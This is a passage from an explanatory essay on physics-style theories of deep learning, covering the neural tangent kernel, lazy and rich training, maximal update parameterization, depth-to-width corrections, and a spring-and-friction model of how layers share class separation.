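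He therefore looks for simplicity instead in the correlations between a network's outputs on different inputs, taken over many random settings of its starting weights. There could be exponentially many of these too, but if the layers are wide enough, only the correlations between pairs of inputs matter. For 1,000 training examples, about 500,000 numbers are then enough, however many weights the network has.

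Networks have symmetries, and Simon and colleagues report that these lead to conserved quantities, as they do in physics. For example, if a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, gradient descent in very small steps changes both weights but keeps a² − b² constant. If a starts at 3 and b at 1, the difference stays at 8 whatever the training data are. Real training uses larger steps and random batches, which break the rule slightly and in predictable ways. The rule is a law derived from the training equations, but because it holds for any data, we can't use it to predict what the network will learn.

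Scale separation is the least certain of the conditions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) uses the term for knowing when one can ignore fine-grained fluctuations at a chosen level of description. This is a goal of the paper's research agenda, which is intended to provide guarantees, or at least diagnostics. Physicists can calculate how fast most details of a magnet stop mattering at larger scales, but nobody has a general way to check whether the details of a trained network stop mattering.

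Physicists can also often start from a case they can solve and add small corrections. For neural networks, the obvious starting case is a network of infinite width, with corrections in powers of one divided by the width.

### The neural tangent kernel

When gradient descent corrects a network's answer on one example, it also changes the answers on other examples. The one-weight network from earlier multiplies its input by θ. Its first training step, on input 2, took θ from 0 to 1.2, which raised the output for input 2 by 2.4 and the output for input 5 by 6. Every step changes the second output 2.5 times as much as the first output.

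For a network with many weights, theorists can calculate this influence by multiplying two gradients. If weight θᵢ moves slightly, the output for input x changes at the rate ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ. Multiplying the rates for two inputs and adding up over all the weights gives the neural tangent kernel:

Θ(x, x′) = Σᵢ ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ × ∂f(x′)/∂θᵢ

When the steps are very small and the loss is the squared error, training then follows

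rate of change of f(x) = η × average over training examples x′ of [error on x′ × Θ(x, x′)]

where the error is the amount by which the output falls short of the right answer. In the one-weight network Θ(x, x′) is x times x′, so it is 4 for inputs 2 and 2, and 10 for inputs 5 and 2, which is where the factor of 2.5 comes from.

The equation holds at any width, but it usually doesn't help much because Θ changes as the weights change. Arthur Jacot and colleagues, who introduced the kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), proved that it stops changing at infinite width. As *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) summarizes the result, the kernel no longer depends on the weights and stays constant throughout training if each layer's learning rate is scaled appropriately.

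The wider a network is, the less each neuron's signal has to change for training to change the output. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of n neurons, and its output is a weighted sum of their signals. To keep that sum from growing with n, trainers start with output weights of about 1/√n. If training has to change the output by 1, each signal needs to move by only about 1/√n in the helpful direction, because the total change is then n × 1/√n × 1/√n = 1. That is about 0.01 with 10,000 neurons and 0.001 with a million. In the limit of infinite width, the output still changes by the required amount, but no individual neuron's signal changes.

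Since the weights hardly move, the network stays very close to its linearization, the straight-line approximation

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + (gradient of f at θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

where θ₀ is the set of starting weights. Training is then as simple as fitting a line to data, and the equation has an exact solution. Theorists can read off from the kernel which functions a given architecture learns most easily. If they also measure the statistics of the inputs, they can predict the test loss accurately.

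But the network does not learn features here. Although people disagree about what a feature is, they agree that learning one requires the signals of the hidden neurons to change, and here those signals stay the same. The network makes its predictions from the random features it started with. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) goes through the derivation, notes that nothing inside the network affects how it learns, and concludes, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning."

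*On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* left open whether feature learning matters in ordinary networks, in which case linearized copies should do much worse, or whether random features account for most of the success. The evidence since then is mixed but mostly favours feature learning. Simon and colleagues report that linearized models often need more training examples than real networks do. However, in the experiments of *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), fully connected networks generally did better when their features stayed frozen, while convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of an image, did not. Recent evidence also suggests that fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a narrower task) is nearly linear. If so, the kernel theory may describe fine-tuning well because the model has already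 learned its features.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that it is too hasty to conclude that networks in the neural tangent kernel limit don't learn features. Each neuron's contribution is vanishingly small, but infinitely many of them can add up to a significant effect on the output, and the paper proposes a way to recover features from a network in this limit. It accepts that in a network with one hidden layer, that layer's signals stay random and fixed. The objection is therefore partly about where to look for features, and it doesn't show that an individual neuron can learn to respond to pointed ears.

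A mathematically correct derivation can miss the phenomenon that most needs explaining, as the kernel theory does. Landau's theory of magnets is similar, in that his exponent of 1/2 also followed from his assumptions. If a derivation is correct, its conclusion follows from the training rule and the approximations, but researchers still have to check whether the approximations suit real networks.

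### A second limit in which features change

The features were frozen because of how theorists had scaled the network, not because of infinite width itself. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the alternative of dividing the output by the width n instead of by its square root. Each neuron's change is then multiplied by 1/n before it reaches the output, so however wide the network is, every signal has to move by about 1 to change the output by 1 (n × 1 × 1/n = 1). The untrained network's output is close to zero because its random signals nearly cancel, but its features change substantially during training.

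Theorists call training lazy when the weights barely move and rich when the features change. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) showed that essentially any model with adjustable parameters, not just a neural network, can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. Suppose a model's output is α(θ² − 1), θ starts at 1, and the correct output is 6. With α = 1, θ has to rise to about 2.65, and the slope of the output with respect to θ goes from 2 to 5.3. With α = 100, θ only has to reach 1.03, and the slope changes by 3 per cent, so a straight line approximates the output well throughout training.

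Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment of this kind on a network with one hidden layer of 200 neurons, trained to imitate a smaller network with three. When they multiplied the output by 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied it by 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell. This is an intervention in Woodward's sense. The experimenters controlled whether the network learned features by changing one number, without needing to know what any neuron computed.

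Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, shows that for wide networks this is the only choice left once training works at all. He takes a three-layer network without thresholds and makes three demands:

- The output should change at a rate that doesn't depend on the width.
- The change in each layer's signals should help to lower the loss.
- No layer's own weight update should be too small to matter.

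These demands give six conditions on nine unknown quantities, which leaves three free. Fixing the initial size of the signals in the two hidden layers determines two of them. The third is a number r, which Karkada calls the richness. The change in a hidden layer's signals grows with the width n as n^r.

The combined signals of n neurons have a size of about √n. At r = 1/2, they therefore change by the same fraction at any width. At r = 0, they change by about 1 per cent when n is 10,000 and by less in wider networks. At r = 1/4, they change by about 10 per cent in a layer of 10,000 neurons but only 1 per cent in a layer of 100 million. So a real network's behaviour shifts gradually from lazy to rich as r increases, but at infinite width it is lazy for every r below 1/2.

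Karkada's argument is deliberately informal, and he credits the rigorous proofs to Greg Yang and Edward Hu. It also covers only the start of training, so it predicts how much the features will move at first but not where they will end up or how good the final network will be. He suggests that understanding the rich case as well as the lazy one may be the main open problem in the theory of practical deep learning.

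### Learning rates across widths

The setting with r = 1/2 is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP. It is useful in practice because the best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a large one, and trying many learning rates on a large network takes a lot of compute.

Theorists write the learning rate as η = η₀ × widthᶜ, deriving the exponent c mathematically and finding η₀ by experiment. If c were −1 for some layer, a network ten times as wide would need a learning rate ten times smaller there. With the right exponents, the best η₀ should be about the same at every width. Simon and colleagues reproduce the main test, in which Yang and others trained transformers (the architecture behind current language models) of various widths on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under the usual settings but stayed nearly constant under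 μP, so one could find it on a small network and then use it on a big one.

In an interview with Imbue, the company that supported the work on learning mechanics, Jamie Simon compares this to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one, which is informative only if the engineer knows how stresses change with size. He says companies used the technique a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, is more sceptical about deep learning theory in general, but counts this as one of the few cases in which theory predicts behaviour well outside the conditions in which it was developed.

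The derivation doesn't fully explain this success because it describes the limit of infinite width, while practical networks have widths far smaller than their number of training examples. Transferring settings from small networks to large ones works only if the best settings stop changing at quite modest widths, and the theory doesn't predict the width at which this happens. Later studies made some progress by finding that a few statistics of the weight matrices converge quickly under μP as width grows, and that these statistics approximately determine the best settings.

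On Woodward's account, μP explains why a learning rate that worked at width 500 fails at width 5,000 under the usual settings, because it predicts what would have happened with different scaling. It doesn't yet explain why results from small networks predict those from large ones so well. So even a derived theory can depend on a regularity known only from experiments.

### Depth divided by width

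Roberts and Yaida, in the book based on their work with Boris Hanin, take a different route to feature learning. They keep the original scaling and treat a real network as an infinitely wide one plus corrections:

(infinite-width result) + (first correction)/n + (second correction)/n² + …

In the first correction, the outputs depend on groups of four neurons as well as pairs, in the second on groups of six, and so on. Stopping after the first correction gives a theory that researchers can still calculate with.

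They then work out how the corrections change from one layer to the next, using a method modelled on the renormalization group, and find that the first correction grows in proportion to the number of layers, L. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, therefore has to be small. A network with 10 layers of 1,000 neurons has a ratio of 0.01. If we ignore the other factors in each term, the first correction is about 1 per cent and the next about one part in 10,000, so a theory that stops after the first leaves out very little. A network with 50 layers of 100 neurons has a ratio of 0.5, and its successive terms are about 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Stopping after the first then leaves out too much for the theory to be reliable.

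The ratio also affects how well a network can learn. At zero, the network learns no features, and Roberts and Yaida say that it isn't really deep, however many layers it has. When the ratio is small but not zero, the network does learn features. When it is large, the outputs depend heavily on which random weights the network started with, and training tends to fail. By this reasoning, the network with 50 narrow layers is hard to train for the same reason it is hard to describe. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, raise the best ratio, so deeper networks can be trained and their behavior can be calculated.

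Another result concerns how the size of a signal changes across layers. If each layer multiplied a signal by 1.1, 50 layers would make it about 117 times as large, and if each layer multiplied it by 0.9, only half a per cent would be left. Roberts explains that one can calculate initial weights that prevent this growth or decay. The calculation also identifies classes of functions that neurons apply to their inputs. Within a class, only a few of a function's coefficients affect the large-scale behaviour. This is a small example of what Batterman and Rice want from an explanation, because it shows which details don't matter.

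This theory is in some tension with the rich limit. Roberts says that infinitely wide networks do not learn representations, whereas Simon and colleagues say it is now widely accepted that they can. Both can be right, because Roberts means networks with the original scaling. But the two approaches suggest different answers to whether a real network learns features because its width is finite. Many theorists hold what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that a real network is a rough approximation to an infinite one, just as a weather simulation on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. On this view, finite size usually makes performance worse, and its only benefit is saving money. Simon and colleagues say that a general benefit of finite size that can't be achieved any other way would refute the hypothesis. Feature learning is not such a benefit, because infinitely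 wide networks with the rich scaling also learn features.

Infinite depth raises a similar problem. Signals change smoothly from layer to layer if theorists multiply each layer's contribution by one over the depth, but change randomly if they multiply it by one over the square root of the depth. Transformers trained in these two ways reach different kinds of solution, and it isn't clear which limit matters more, whereas in thermodynamics there is rarely any doubt about which limit describes a bottle of gas.

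### The learning mechanics programme

Simon and 13 co-authors, Jacot and Karkada among them, published their case for a theory of this kind in April 2026. Deep learning has many small theories, and they argue that these are starting to form a single science, for which they set seven requirements. Learning mechanics should be:

- fundamental, starting from a basic description of how networks train;
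- mathematical, making exact statements about quantities;
- predictive, so that simple experiments can check it;
- comprehensive, covering training, internal representations and final weights together;
- intuitive, preferring simple insight to technical difficulty;
- useful to engineers and to people who work on AI safety;
- humble, stating clearly where it stops working.

The first requirement matters most for phenomenological models. Simon and colleagues consider interim assumptions about weights or performance useful, but add that someone should ultimately explain them from first principles. By this standard, the Ginzburg–Landau equations were acceptable in 1950 but incomplete until 1959. A phenomenological model of a network would likewise be a legitimate step, but its assumptions would still need to be explained.

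However, "first principles" here means the equations of training, not the computation inside a trained network. A theory could satisfy all seven requirements without explaining how a network recognizes a cat. Simon and colleagues acknowledge this and leave questions of meaning to mechanistic interpretability, which they compare to biology.

Some proponents of these theories support their optimism with analogies to physics. They describe learning as a kind of motion, in which gradients push a network through the space of possible weights. They compare infinite width to the limit of infinitely many particles, in which physicists derive the ideal gas law. They compare networks without thresholds to the hydrogen atom, because both are simple enough to solve exactly but still informative. For example, when such a network starts from small weights, it learns the strongest patterns in the data first,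 and ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. μP resembles the Reynolds number, which engineers use to predict whether the flow in a pipe will be turbulent without calculating the flow. Empirical regularities such as scaling laws resemble the laws of Boyle and Kepler, which were also discovered before anyone could explain them.

These analogies are good sources of methods, but they draw on a selective history, for the same reason that the famous phenomenological models are a selective sample. The individual results are better evidence than the analogies, and so far no single theory meets all seven requirements. The kernel theory is fundamental, mathematical and predictive within its limits, but far from comprehensive. μP is useful and correct about learning rates, but explains little about what the features are.

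Simon and colleagues also reply to several objections, including that people have looked for a theory for decades without finding one. They answer that today's networks are recent, that many physicists and mathematicians have joined the search, and that other sciences also took decades. The last point is weak, because people would also have searched for decades without success if there were no theory to find.

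Simon and colleagues have a better answer to the objection that large language models are too complicated for a theory built on toy examples. A local theory of one part of the system can help before there is a theory of the whole, as μP already does. To those who care only about a model's high-level behaviour, they reply that models need study at several levels, which they compare to physics, biology and psychology. Some people expect AI to work out its own theory before we do. Simon and colleagues predict that human experts will stay involved, and add that people who want to oversee AI will need a theory that humans can read. This need would remain whether humans or AI found the theory.

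### Reasons to doubt that the programme will work

Simon and colleagues almost entirely accept another objection, that a theory of deep learning needs a theory of data. Roberts shows why using images of nine pixels, each black or white. There are 512 possible images and about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. Averaged over all these ways, no learning method does better than guessing on images it hasn't seen. Networks generalize because real photographs and their labels have structure, so any derivation of generalization needs a premise about that structure.

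There is no accepted premise about the structure of real data. Researchers know some regularities, such as that images and sounds share certain statistical patterns across scales, and that in most languages a few words are very common while most are rare, in roughly the same proportions. But many of the derivations that include feature learning assume that the inputs are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and photographs do not resemble such inputs.

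One reply is that an effective theory doesn't have to derive everything it uses. The viscosity in the Navier–Stokes equations is measured, and the kernel theory predicts test loss well from measured statistics of the data. This works because theorists know which statistics the kernel theory needs. For networks that learn features, Simon and colleagues list as open questions which statistics would be enough and whether they stay the same throughout training.

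Nguyen questions whether scale separation holds in deep learning. In mature sciences, he says, researchers can usually tell which level to look at for an answer, such as atoms or cells. In deep learning, it is often unclear whether a behaviour comes from single neurons, interactions between layers, the training process or the data. He writes that the field "defies effective hierarchical abstraction".

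This seems right for most questions about trained networks. If a language model gives false answers about one topic, nobody can say in advance which level is responsible. But Nguyen's own example, μP, shows that it can't be true of every question. The best learning rate for a wide network depends on the width and a few other settings, and hardly at all on the individual weights. Woodward's point that irrelevance is a matter of degree and depends on the outcome applies here too. Scale separation can hold for the learning rate but fail for the false answers, so a theorist has to establish it for each outcome.

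The last doubt is about universality. Simon and colleagues report that networks with different architectures, and even image and text networks, seem to develop similar internal representations, and that the similarity grows as the networks get larger and better. If so, most of the details that distinguish them don't matter, which is what made physicists' theories of magnets possible. But they also cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues that found the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

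Two measures of similarity can disagree about the same pair of networks. Suppose one network represents a cat, a lion, a car and a truck by the numbers 0, 1, 10 and 11, and another by 0, 1, 3 and 4. The networks match perfectly on a measure that compares only which item is nearest to which, because both pair the animals and pair the vehicles. They differ clearly on a measure that compares distances, because the gap between lion and car is nine times the gap between cat and lion in the first network and only twice in the second. Physicists didn't have this problem with the critical exponent, because they agreed on how to measure a magnet's magnetization.

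Some of the evidence for universality compares what networks produce, so it doesn't require choosing a measure of internal similarity. Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise, and several with different architectures produced nearly identical images when researchers started them from the same noise. But physicists could also derive universality from the details of their systems, and theorists have done this for networks only in simplified settings, such as networks with random features or without thresholds.

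## A model of springs and friction compared with small networks

The theories in the last section start from the rule that updates the weights. In *A spring–block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, Shi, Pan and Dokmanić (2024) started instead from the behavior of trained networks. They measured how much each layer contributes to sorting the data, then looked for a simple physical system that behaves the same way. They chose a row of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a rough surface. They didn't derive this system from gradient descent, so it is a phenomenological model, and few models in deep learning fit the definition so clearly.

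### He and Su's law

When photographs pass through a network that tells cats from dogs, the signals for different cats usually become more alike from layer to layer, and less like the signals for dogs. We can measure this by comparing two variances at each layer. The within-class variance is how much signals differ among cats and among dogs. The between-class variance is how far the average cat signal is from the average dog signal. A layer separates the data well if the within-class variance is small compared with the between-class variance.

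He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, found that each layer multiplies a ratio of this kind by about the same factor, ρ:

ratio after ℓ layers = ρ^ℓ × ratio in the raw data

In one network with 20 layers, ρ was 0.818, so the ratio halved about every three and a half layers and fell to about 2 per cent of its original value after 19 layers. He and Su call this the law of equi-separation. If the law held exactly, the logarithm of the ratio would fall by the same amount at each layer, and its correlation with layer number would be −1. In nine networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, the correlations were between −0.997 and −1.

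Those figures are less impressive because He and Su tried five or seven learning rates for each training method and kept the network that fit the law best. They also shrank the pictures to 10 by 10 pixels and usually trained on only 1,000 of them. The law disappeared when they left out batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals in each layer, and it was less clear in some convolutional networks and in deeper residual ones. It doesn't seem to hold for the language model BERT. So the correlations show that the law can hold almost exactly in a well-tuned network, but not that it usually does. He and Su said that finding the mechanism behind the law was perhaps the most pressing question.

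They thank Cheng Shi, among others, for reproducing their results. Shi and his two co-authors then asked why some networks don't obey the law. By their account, these networks are as common as the ones that do.

### Load curves

Shi and colleagues define the separation at layer ℓ as

D_ℓ = log(within-class variance / between-class variance)

where each variance is a total over all the neurons in the layer. A layer's contribution is the amount by which it lowers D. For example, if the within-class variance is eight times the between-class variance before a layer and four times after it, the layer contributes log 2, or about 0.69. A layer that took the ratio from two to one would contribute the same amount.

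They call the graph of D against the layer number the load curve. If every layer reduces D by the same amount, as in He and Su's law, the curve is a straight line. If the deep layers (those nearest the output) reduce D the most, the curve is concave, staying high and then dropping steeply at the end. If the shallow layers reduce D the most, the curve is convex, dropping steeply at first and then leveling off.

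To see what determines the shape, they trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and averaged the results over 10 runs. They varied nonlinearity through the function that each neuron applies to its signal. This function passed on positive signals unchanged and multiplied negative ones by a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 1 nothing happens to the signal, so the whole network is linear. At α = 0 the neuron blocks negative signals completely, as in the widely used ReLU function. They varied training noise in four ways:

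- by replacing a fraction p of the labels at random and adding noise of variance p² to the images;
- by raising the learning rate;
- by raising the dropout rate;
- by making the batches smaller.

With strong nonlinearity and little noise, the load curves were concave, meaning that most of the class separation happened in the deep layers. More noise straightened the curves, and still more made them convex. Nearly linear networks with a lot of noise also had convex curves. All four kinds of noise gave the same sequence of shapes. Shi and colleagues arranged the curves on a grid, with noise along one side and nonlinearity along the other, and called the result a phase diagram. The shapes change gradually across the grid, without the sudden transitions the name might suggest, such as water freezing.

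The diagram helps explain why He and Su found straight lines. The learning rate is one source of noise, so when they chose the learning rate that gave the straightest line, they also chose the amount of noise that balanced their networks' nonlinearity. With a different learning rate, many of the same networks would have had bent curves.

However, part of the phase diagram depends on how one measures separation. Suppose that the average cat and the average dog differ only horizontally, with a between-class variance of 1, and that the variance within each class is 1 horizontally and 8 vertically. Shi and colleagues' ratio is (1 + 8)/1 = 9. If a linear layer halves vertical distances, the vertical variance falls to 2 and the ratio falls to 3. He and Su's measure counts only variation in directions where the class averages differ, so it stays at 1. They say that linear transformations leave their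 measure roughly unchanged, and that nonlinearity is therefore crucial to their law. On their measure, a purely linear network would hardly separate the data, and the linear row of the diagram would look quite different.

### The chain of blocks

Imagine seven blocks in a row on a rough table, one for each hidden layer. A spring joins the first block to a wall, more springs join each block to the next, and a final spring joins the last block to a fixed target at distance y. At the start all the blocks are at the wall, so the last spring is stretched over the whole distance and pulls. The position x_ℓ of block ℓ then obeys

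acceleration = k(x_(ℓ+1) − 2x_ℓ + x_(ℓ−1)) − γ × velocity + friction + random force

The first term is the difference between the pulls of the springs on either side of the block, where k is their stiffness. The second is a drag that stops the block from oscillating. Friction holds a block still until the other forces exceed a threshold, and then opposes its motion.

Each part of the chain stands for something in the network:

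- The extension of a spring is the separation that its layer contributes.
- The pull on the last block is the training loss, which drives learning.
- Friction is nonlinearity, which weakens or spoils the gradient signal before it reaches the shallow layers.
- The random force is training noise.

The distance from a block to the target corresponds to D, so the chain also has a load curve. Friction can differ between the two directions. Shi and colleagues write μ→ for friction on a block moving towards the target and μ← for friction on one moving back towards the wall.

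In a chain of three blocks and four springs with total length 4 and stiffness 1, each spring would extend by 1 if there were no friction. With a rightward friction of 0.2, each block stops as soon as the spring on its right pulls only 0.2 harder than the spring on its left. Each spring therefore extends 0.2 more than the one before, and since the extensions add up to 4, they are 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3. Because the extensions increase toward the last spring, the load curve is concave.

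Now let the leftward friction be 0.6 and add noise. Shi and colleagues treat noise more generally, but suppose that it consists of pushes of a fixed size, as often to the left as to the right. The extensions then settle at these values:

| Size of the random pushes | Spring 1 | Spring 2 | Spring 3 | Spring 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
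| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 or more | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A push of 0.1 to the right helps a block overcome friction, so it keeps moving until the springs differ by only 0.1. An equal push to the left can't overcome the friction of 0.6 and move the block back, so the noise works like a ratchet. Pushes of 0.2 exactly cancel the rightward friction, and the springs are equal. Larger pushes drive the blocks too far to the right.

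Once the pushes are large enough to move blocks both ways, friction reduces each rightward push by 0.2 and each leftward push by 0.6. The average force is then 0.2 to the right, and the blocks settle where the springs pull back with equal force. In general, Shi and colleagues find that under strong noise each spring differs from the one before by (μ→ − μ←)/2k, which here is (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2.

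If friction were the same in both directions, noise could straighten the load curve but never make it convex. The convex curves in the phase diagram therefore require leftward friction to be greater than rightward friction.

### Even separation and test accuracy

Shi and colleagues also connect the shape of the load curve with generalization. They shade each position in their network diagrams by test accuracy, and each position in the corresponding diagram for the chain by elastic energy. For a given total length, this energy is lowest when all the springs are equally stretched. In the example, it is 2 for equal springs and 2.1 when the extensions run from 0.7 to 1.3. Shi and colleagues infer from an argument about stability that networks should generalize better when their layers share the work evenly, and they report that real networks do.

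He and Su make a related argument that a network is more robust to small changes in its weights when each layer reduces the variance ratio by the same factor. If two layers together reduce the ratio to 1/16 of its original value, each could multiply it by 1/4, or one could multiply it by 1/2 and the other by 1/8. If small changes to the weights add 0.01 to every factor, the final ratio rises by about 8 per cent in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. But He and Su admit that the changes are unlikely to be the same size in every layer. The argument also concerns how well the network separates its training data, which isn't the same as accuracy on new data.

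He and Su compared two networks with about the same training loss. One obeyed the law and got 23.85 per cent of the test examples right. The other, which broke the law because they had used frozen training, got 19.67 per cent right. Both scores are poor, and freezing part of a network changes much more than how evenly the work is spread across its layers. They also say that some networks with good test performance don't obey the law.

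The revised version of *A spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) adds a more practical test on a convolutional network. Shi and colleagues trained the network with dropout, an intervention that an engineer could repeat. The load curve became straighter and the network generalized better, as the theory suggests.

The comparison doesn't show that the straighter load curve caused the improvement. Engineers used dropout to reduce overfitting long before anyone drew a load curve, and it may have improved generalization by another route and straightened the curve as a side effect. The curve would then be a sign of better generalization but not its cause, like a falling barometer before a storm. A better test would compare networks with equally straight load curves but different amounts of dropout. If a straighter curve causes the improvement, these networks should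 generalize about equally well.

### Which claims the experiments tested

When Shi and colleagues changed the noise or the slope α and retrained the networks, they intervened on one variable and observed another. By Woodward's standard, the experiments support the claim that noise and nonlinearity affect how learning is distributed across layers. The experiments would support this claim even if the chain of springs were a bad model of the networks.

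The learning rate is the most confounded of the four interventions, because it also changes how far the weights move in a given number of steps. One could test whether all four act through a single quantity by checking whether a change in one can offset a change in another. For instance, if halving the dropout rate bends a load curve, some smaller batch size should restore it.

The claim that nonlinearity acts like friction is an analogy, since networks have no friction to change. The experiments changed α in the networks and μ→ in the simulated chain, and compared how the curves bent. A direct test would track the gradient as it passes backwards through the layers and check whether each layer reduces it by a roughly constant amount, as friction reduces each block's pull.

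The chain also matches the network less closely than the plots suggest. Shi and colleagues compared training over time in a fully connected network with seven hidden layers and in the chain, for three settings that gave concave, straight and convex curves. They rescaled the chain's values to match the network's. According to the settings in the supplement, they also chose the chain's friction separately for each comparison to make the curves agree, while the network used ReLU in all three. The friction therefore changed even though it was meant to represent the neurons' nonlinearity, which stayed the same.

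The chain makes some predictions that are more exact than "concave" or "convex". With equal friction at every block, each spring is longer than the one before by the same amount, so the load curve has to be part of a parabola and can't bend one way and then the other. But the supplement reports some wavy load curves, as well as exceptions on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that is harder to classify than MNIST. Giving each block its own friction could reproduce a wavy curve, but with seven adjustable frictions one could reproduce almost any curve.

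The order in which layers learn is another possible problem. In the chain, the pull reaches the last block first. If the noise is at the level that makes the final curve straight, the other blocks have no tendency to drift until the springs pull on them, so the deep layers should start to separate the data before the shallow ones. He and Su saw the opposite early in training, when the layers nearest the input improved faster. The other layers caught up later. This does not refute the model, because their different measure and their use of batch normalization might account for the result. Researchers can investigate the disagreement by recording both measures while they train the same network.

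### Where the asymmetric friction comes from

Shi and colleagues give a reason for the asymmetry that doesn't depend on the shape of the curves. If dropout disturbs the signals in every layer, the disturbances accumulate from the shallow layers to the deep ones, and the deepest layer receives the most noise. In the chain, the steady pull is always to the right, so only noise can push a block to the left, and leftward friction, μ←, matters only when there is noise. Shi and colleagues take μ← to represent this accumulation of noise across layers.

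This makes it plausible that noise hinders the deep layers most, as a convex load curve requires. It doesn't give the size of the leftward friction, which isn't derived from any measurement of noise in a network either. The explanation also fits corrupted images and dropout better than wrong labels. Corrupted images and dropout disturb the signals on their way through the network, but a wrong label affects only the final comparison with the network's output. The resulting error then travels backwards and reaches the deepest layer first.

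The two frictions also represent different things. In their phase diagram for the chain, Shi and colleagues kept the leftward friction μ← at 0.2 and varied only the rightward friction μ→. They had to keep some leftward friction even where μ→ was zero, because a linear network with a lot of noise has a convex load curve. So μ← can't represent nonlinearity.

Shi and colleagues seem to have had an independent reason for the direction of the asymmetry but chosen its size to fit the data. Hodgkin and Huxley similarly fitted their powers of n and m to the squid axon, but they had measured the conductances directly and could test the fitted equations on a spike they hadn't used for the fitting. The closest equivalent here would be to estimate both frictions from one set of networks and then predict the load curves of another set without further adjustment.

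### Other mechanical models

Shi and colleagues cite a well-known predecessor of the chain from the study of earthquakes. In 1967 Robert Burridge and Leon Knopoff modelled a geological fault as a row of blocks, joined by springs, that moves slowly over a rough surface. A block sticks until the pull of the springs exceeds friction, then slips, which can make its neighbours slip too. Small slips are far more common than large ones, as in real seismic records, which contain about ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 for every one of magnitude 6.

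Although the Burridge–Knopoff earthquake model contains no details about rock, its springs and friction represent real physical features, because rock is elastic and the two sides of a fault rub against each other. The springs in Shi and colleagues' chain are less closely connected to what they represent. Reproducing a pattern can also prove little, since simulated sandpiles, which have no springs, produce a mixture of many small events and few large ones similar to the earthquake model's.

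Other mechanical systems can also reproduce the phase diagram. Shi and colleagues tried adding the noise to a block's velocity, where friction doesn't act on the noise. They considered this less physically realistic but found qualitatively similar behaviour, and their supplement contains further variants with similar diagrams. In *What a folding ruler can tell us about neural networks*, a University of Basel press release, Morsch (2025) describes a version we can try by hand. If we pull one end of a folding ruler slowly and steadily, only some of its sections open, but if we pull fast and shake it a little, it unfolds evenly.

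Morsch quotes Shi as linking the slow pull with a network whose shallow layers do most of the learning. In the theory, the slow pull corresponds to low noise, which leaves most of the learning to the deep layers. The sections that open first are presumably those nearest the hand, which correspond to the deepest layers because the pull comes from the output end. A reader who knew only the ruler could not notice the mistake, because nothing about a ruler determines which end is the input.

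Since several systems give the same diagram, we can't use it to tell which of them most resembles a network. One could see this as a weakness, because the evidence doesn't support the details of the friction. Batterman and Rice might see it as the beginning of an explanation. If every system with a shared load, resistance and directional noise behaves this way, those three features may be all that matters, and networks may have them too. But this would count as an explanation in their sense only if someone proved that networks belong to this class of systems. Shi and colleagues have shown by experiment that some networks behave like its members.

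*Learning with springs and sticks* (Mantilla Calderón and Aspuru-Guzik, 2025) describes a system with springs that itself learns, and studies how its ability to learn a distribution of data relates to its free energy. The paper reports a barrier, caused by fluctuations in the system's surroundings, beyond which the system can't learn. It doesn't address how layers share the work, so it isn't a rival to the model of springs and friction.

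### The case for starting from large-scale behaviour

Shi and colleagues defend their approach partly by pointing to the limits of the alternatives. Most theories that start from individual neurons deal with shallow networks, linear networks, or the neural tangent kernel, where features don't change. Even with one hidden layer, the starting weights, width, learning rate, batch size and data all interact, which makes it hard to derive feature learning from the behavior of individual neurons. They compare their theory to thermodynamics, which related heat, pressure and work before physicists could derive those relations from molecules. They also chose a system people already understand well. Anyone who has dragged something heavy on a spring can guess what more friction will do, so the theory easily meets de Regt's criterion of intelligibility.

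This is a good argument for trying a top-down theory, and the phase diagram suggests the attempt was worthwhile, since it covers networks that are both deep and nonlinear. But the argument doesn't rule out bottom-up theories explaining such networks too. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) presents a mathematical theory of how networks learn features layer by layer, and tests its predictions of how many training examples are needed to learn particular features. In a three-layer version of the theory's own model, which had to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, the features emerged sharply near the predicted numbers of examples, averaged over 100 random samples of the data. That result is more exact than any success the spring theory has had, although it comes from a simplified model of training.

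The spring theory also leaves out variables that are known to matter. Multiplying a network's output by a constant can switch the network between lazy and rich training, but nothing in the chain clearly corresponds to that constant. The total distance the chain must cover is fixed from the start, so the theory predicts how much each layer contributes to separating the data but not how well the trained network separates it.

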